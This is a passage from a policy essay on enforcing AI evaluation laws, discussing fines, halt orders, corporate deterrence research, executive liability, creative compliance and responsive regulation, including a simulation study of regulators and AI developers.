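The calculation leaves out halt orders, lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation. A halt order can change the answer. Suppose the company faces the same 50% chance of a penalty, but the penalty also takes the new model off the market for 90 days. By skipping the review, the company would gain 30 days of sales and lose an expected 45, so it would lose money even before paying a fine. This is true however well the model sells, because the cost of a halt rises with sales. At a 50% chance, any halt longer than 60 days would make skipping the review a losing choice.

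A government can also raise the chance of a penalty. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that officials can easily check whether a developer submitted a model for review, but not whether its internal practices match its public promises. A developer that skips a compulsory review will probably be caught, so escaping a fine depends mainly on whether officials act and win in court. A developer that neglects its internal safeguards can hide that more easily.

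A 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, which mostly concerns crimes by individuals, concludes that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity. If the same holds for companies, governments may gain more from better monitoring than from higher fines. For a company that only compares expected costs, though, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of paying it. Certainty would matter more if managers ignored unlikely penalties or expected to leave before the company had to pay.

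### What has deterred other companies

Research on companies supports penalties less than this arithmetic might suggest. In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) reviewed 265 eligible studies of how laws, punishments, inspections and other official measures affect corporate offending. Of the 25 average effects they calculated, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant. They called the overall findings inconclusive.

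The results for inspections and other regulatory policies depended on the study design. Eight studies that compared groups of companies showed a significant deterrent effect on average, while 18 correlational studies showed none. CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a US Justice Department summary of the review, reports that regulatory policy had no effect on companies, but it draws on the 18 correlational studies. Correlations can mislead here because regulators often inspect the worst companies most, which makes inspections look less effective than they are.

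Weak methods may also have exaggerated some of the benefits. Simpson and colleagues found stronger deterrence in non-experimental studies and in studies that did not control for other differences between companies, though they could make these comparisons for only a few kinds of measure. Older studies also showed stronger effects than newer ones in all but one of the groups they could examine by date.

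Combinations of measures did better. Across six studies of companies, Simpson and colleagues found a small but significant deterrent effect when governments used several kinds of measure together. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later analysis by most of the same team, drew 80 results from 58 studies and found that combinations consistently deterred both companies and individuals. The researchers suggest that regular inspections combined with education or cooperation with an industry may have a substantial effect.

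The effect of inspections is easier to measure when workplaces are chosen at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that had not been inspected. Injury rates fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. It found no evidence that inspections reduced jobs or sales, or put companies out of business.

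Officials chose the 409 workplaces at random, but the comparison was not a true experiment because the researchers did not have the list from which they were drawn. The researchers instead compared them with similar workplaces in the same industries and regions. The US Department of Labor's review of the study rated its causal evidence as moderate for this reason. The review also noted that injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, which makes it likely that the inspections caused at least part of the fall.

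The same researchers later ran a much larger study, described in Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. It covered 13,251 hazardous American workplaces that entered a federal inspection lottery between 2001 and 2010. Serious injuries fell by only 3% at the selected workplaces over the year of the inspection and the next three years, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The true effect of an inspection was probably somewhat larger, because inspectors never reached about a fifth of the selected workplaces and later visited 24% of the others. Even so, the trial suggests that the 9.4% estimate was too optimistic for inspections in general.

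Publicity may achieve more per case. In 2009 the federal safety regulator began issuing press releases about workplaces with serious violations, using a cutoff to decide which to publicise. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to estimate the effect on other workplaces and found that one press release improved compliance as much as 210 extra inspections. An American Economic Association summary reports 73% fewer violations at other companies within about three miles of the publicised workplace. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers wanted to avoid costly reactions from their workers.

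AI researchers can find other jobs more easily than many factory workers, so publicity might put even more pressure on their employers. But frontier developers already attract intense press coverage, and one more announcement may tell their staff little they did not know. Workplace inspectors also have an easier job than AI evaluators, because they can recognise an unguarded saw and injuries are frequent enough to show whether their visits help. Nobody can count AI catastrophes in the same way, so a government could run a testing programme for years without learning whether it had prevented one.

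### The limit on fines and the case for charging executives

In a 1981 article, *"No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick"*, the legal scholar John Coffee explained why fines cannot always deter a company. If a company only compares expected costs and gains, a fine must at least equal the gain from the offence divided by the chance of being caught. But a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose it has $10 million and could gain $1 million by breaking the law. If its chance of being caught is below 10%, the fine would have to exceed $10 million, which is more than it could pay.

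A small AI developer could reach this limit quickly. If a start-up with $200 million could gain $100 million by releasing a model without review, a fine would deter it only if the chance of having to pay was at least 50%. A large developer has more to lose in ordinary cases, but in a catastrophe it too loses nothing more once the damage exceeds what it can pay.

Coffee also worried that large fines hurt employees, customers and small shareholders who had no part in the offence. He proposed that convicted companies pay in newly issued shares, which would go to a fund for victims. This would reduce the value of existing holdings without using cash the company needs for wages. Such a fine could be much larger than one based on turnover. If investors valued a developer with €10 billion in turnover at €300 billion, new shares worth 1% of the company would cost its owners €3 billion, ten times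 the EU maximum.

Any fine on a company may still leave the person who made the decision unpunished. An executive who launches a model early could collect a bonus this year and leave before the company pays a fine three years later. Making executives personally liable is meant to prevent this. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, after inspectors repeatedly found signs of rodents in one of its warehouses. He had delegated sanitation to others, but the Court held that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem. His fine was only $250. Since 2016, British banks have had to name the senior manager responsible for each important area, and regulators can fine these managers or ban them from the industry.

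An AI law could require a named executive to confirm, before each release, that the evaluator had received the access and time the law requires. The executive would then have a personal reason to refuse to sign if the sales team wanted to launch early. This duty is narrower and fairer than liability for any disaster, since even a careful executive cannot guarantee that a model is safe. The fines in California's SB 53, in the Illinois audit law and for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act fall on companies rather than executives.

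Companies can adapt to executive liability too. The criminologist John Braithwaite reported in a 1984 book on drug companies that some had a "vice-president responsible for going to jail", whose job was to take the blame. Executives may also avoid asking for information that would make them liable. Simpson and colleagues saw hints in their results that punishing companies for financial crimes works better than punishing individuals, though they had few studies to compare. A government would therefore be unwise to rely on executive liability alone.

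### Complying on paper

An evaluation can satisfy a law and still reveal very little, whereas parents who reluctantly comply with a vaccine mandate still get their child vaccinated. Suppose Larkspur must give an evaluator 20 business days of access. It could meet that requirement and still teach the evaluator almost nothing by starting the period just before a holiday, providing a slow connection and answering questions at the last moment.

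Simpson and colleagues cite the sociologist Doreen McBarnet's work on "creative" compliance, in which companies follow the wording of a rule but defeat its purpose. They also suggest that regulatory action beyond some point might provoke defiance, but they describe this as conjecture. A heavy fine for breaking a precise rule could make creative compliance more attractive, because it gives a company's lawyers a reason to concentrate on the wording.

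Some companies go further and cheat. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software that detected when a diesel car was undergoing an emissions test and turned its pollution controls fully on. The company later admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. A developer could do something similar by giving evaluators a safer version of a model than the one it planned to sell. Re-checks like those on Gujarat's pollution auditors could expose the substitution if the developer had to save the version the evaluators tested.

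Box-ticking changes how effective a rung on the ladder is. A parent who vaccinates a child reluctantly provides the same protection as an eager one, but a developer that complies reluctantly may provide much less than a willing one, because evaluators depend on its staff to explain the system and point out problems. A harsher law could therefore increase the number of evaluations while making each one less informative. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by letting evaluators report publicly on the access they received, and by treating deliberate obstruction as a failure to undergo the evaluation.

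### Starting gently and escalating

Respect for autonomy is a weaker reason to start with mild policies when the target is a company rather than an individual. Trying a voluntary scheme first can also add a lot of risk, depending heavily on who joins. If none of the five developers in the earlier example volunteers, a government that waits a year accepts a 9.6% chance of disaster instead of 2.5%. If four volunteer, the wait adds only about 1.5 percentage points.

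Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite gave a different reason to begin gently in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Some companies want to obey the law, some obey only when it pays, and others are too disorganised to manage it. A regulator that punishes all of them will antagonise the willing ones and waste money on court cases. If it only ever persuades, the calculating ones will take advantage. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend that it start with persuasion and adjust to how each company responds. Their best-known example is a pyramid of sanctions:

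1. persuasion;
2. a warning letter;
3. a civil penalty;
4. a criminal penalty;
5. suspension of the company's licence;
6. permanent loss of the licence.

The regulator moves up the ladder when a company refuses to cooperate and comes back down when it reforms. Ayres and Braithwaite expect most cases to end near the bottom, because persuasion works when companies know about the sanctions at the top, even if the regulator rarely uses them.

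The pyramid resembles the intervention ladder, but a regulator uses it to decide how to treat a particular company, whereas a legislature can use the ladder to choose one policy for everyone. The pyramid works only if the legislature has already granted the regulator the powers at the top. Lawmakers who follow the ladder and pass only a voluntary scheme leave their regulator with no stronger measures to use. Those who follow responsive regulation pass the strong powers first and hope that officials seldom need them. The EU's AI Act comes close to this, since the Commission can escalate from asking questions to withdrawing a model from the market.

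Schell-Busey and colleagues say their finding about combined measures fits responsive regulation. The finding supports the theory only indirectly, because a company can face several measures at once without any official moving from gentle to harsh in response to its behaviour. Braithwaite's *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) welcomed their analysis as long overdue but acknowledged limits in the evidence behind most of their tests.

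Frontier AI suits responsive regulation in one way, because there are so few developers that officials could get to know each one and remember how it behaved. But familiarity also makes it easier for a company to win officials over. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, so that the groups could object if the regulator became too lenient. For AI developers, that would mean trusting outside groups with some of the secrets that companies now redact.

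### When the first violation could be a disaster

Responsive regulation works through repeated dealings. A company breaks a rule, the regulator responds, and the company behaves better next time. If the first serious violation could release a pathogen or put dangerous model weights on the internet, better behavior afterward may come too late. Curl and Rozenshtein generally present preventing harm and responding to it as a trade-off, but accept that acting in advance may be essential when harm happens too fast for later remedies to work.

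Regulators may also escalate more slowly than companies release models. If a regulator allows 30 days for a reply to its questions, 60 days for discussions and 90 days for an investigation, a developer that releases a model every three months could release two in that time. The European Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic follow-up questions ten weeks after its first requests under the AI Act.

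*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, October 2026) simulates a regulator that escalates in this way. The simulation also includes six invented AI developers, their customers and investors, and the press, and it runs for 40 monthly rounds. The regulator can seek a voluntary commitment, publish a warning, require disclosure, commission an audit or impose a sanction. In runs where fixed rules make its decisions, it must wait between interventions, from three months for a voluntary commitment to ten for a sanction. A critical incident lets it investigate immediately.

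In one simulation run, a language model played the regulator and several other parts. The leading developer lost 36 percentage points of market share in a month after a critical incident, and the regulator commissioned an audit five months later. The researchers wrote the rules for how customers react to incidents. They also decided in advance that an audit would slow a developer's research by 15% for three months and could not stop a release. Different rules could have produced the opposite result, so the run doesn't show that markets punish companies faster than officials do.

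The experiments tested the effect of keeping benchmarks secret, which is one way to stop developers from preparing for the test. They did not compare ways of enforcing the law. In the runs driven by language models, secrecy narrowed the gap between benchmark scores and customer satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three. Dave and colleagues write that the simulation "predicts no real market" and offer it as a source of hypotheses. Researchers could use it to explore whether the regulator's power to skip the waiting periods matters, but they would need evidence from real companies to confirm the answer.

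Responsive regulation allows officials to start above the bottom of the ladder. In his later work, Braithwaite treats a gentle start as a presumption that strong reasons can override, and irreversible harm is a strong reason. Governments can also make the test compulsory from the beginning and reserve gradual escalation for responding to a company's conduct. If Larkspur sends the evaluator an incomplete document, a phone call may be enough. If it repeatedly delays access, officials could extend the review or impose a fine. If it is about to publish the weights of a dangerous model that nobody outside the company has tested, officials would need to stop the release that day, because no later penalty could recall the copies.
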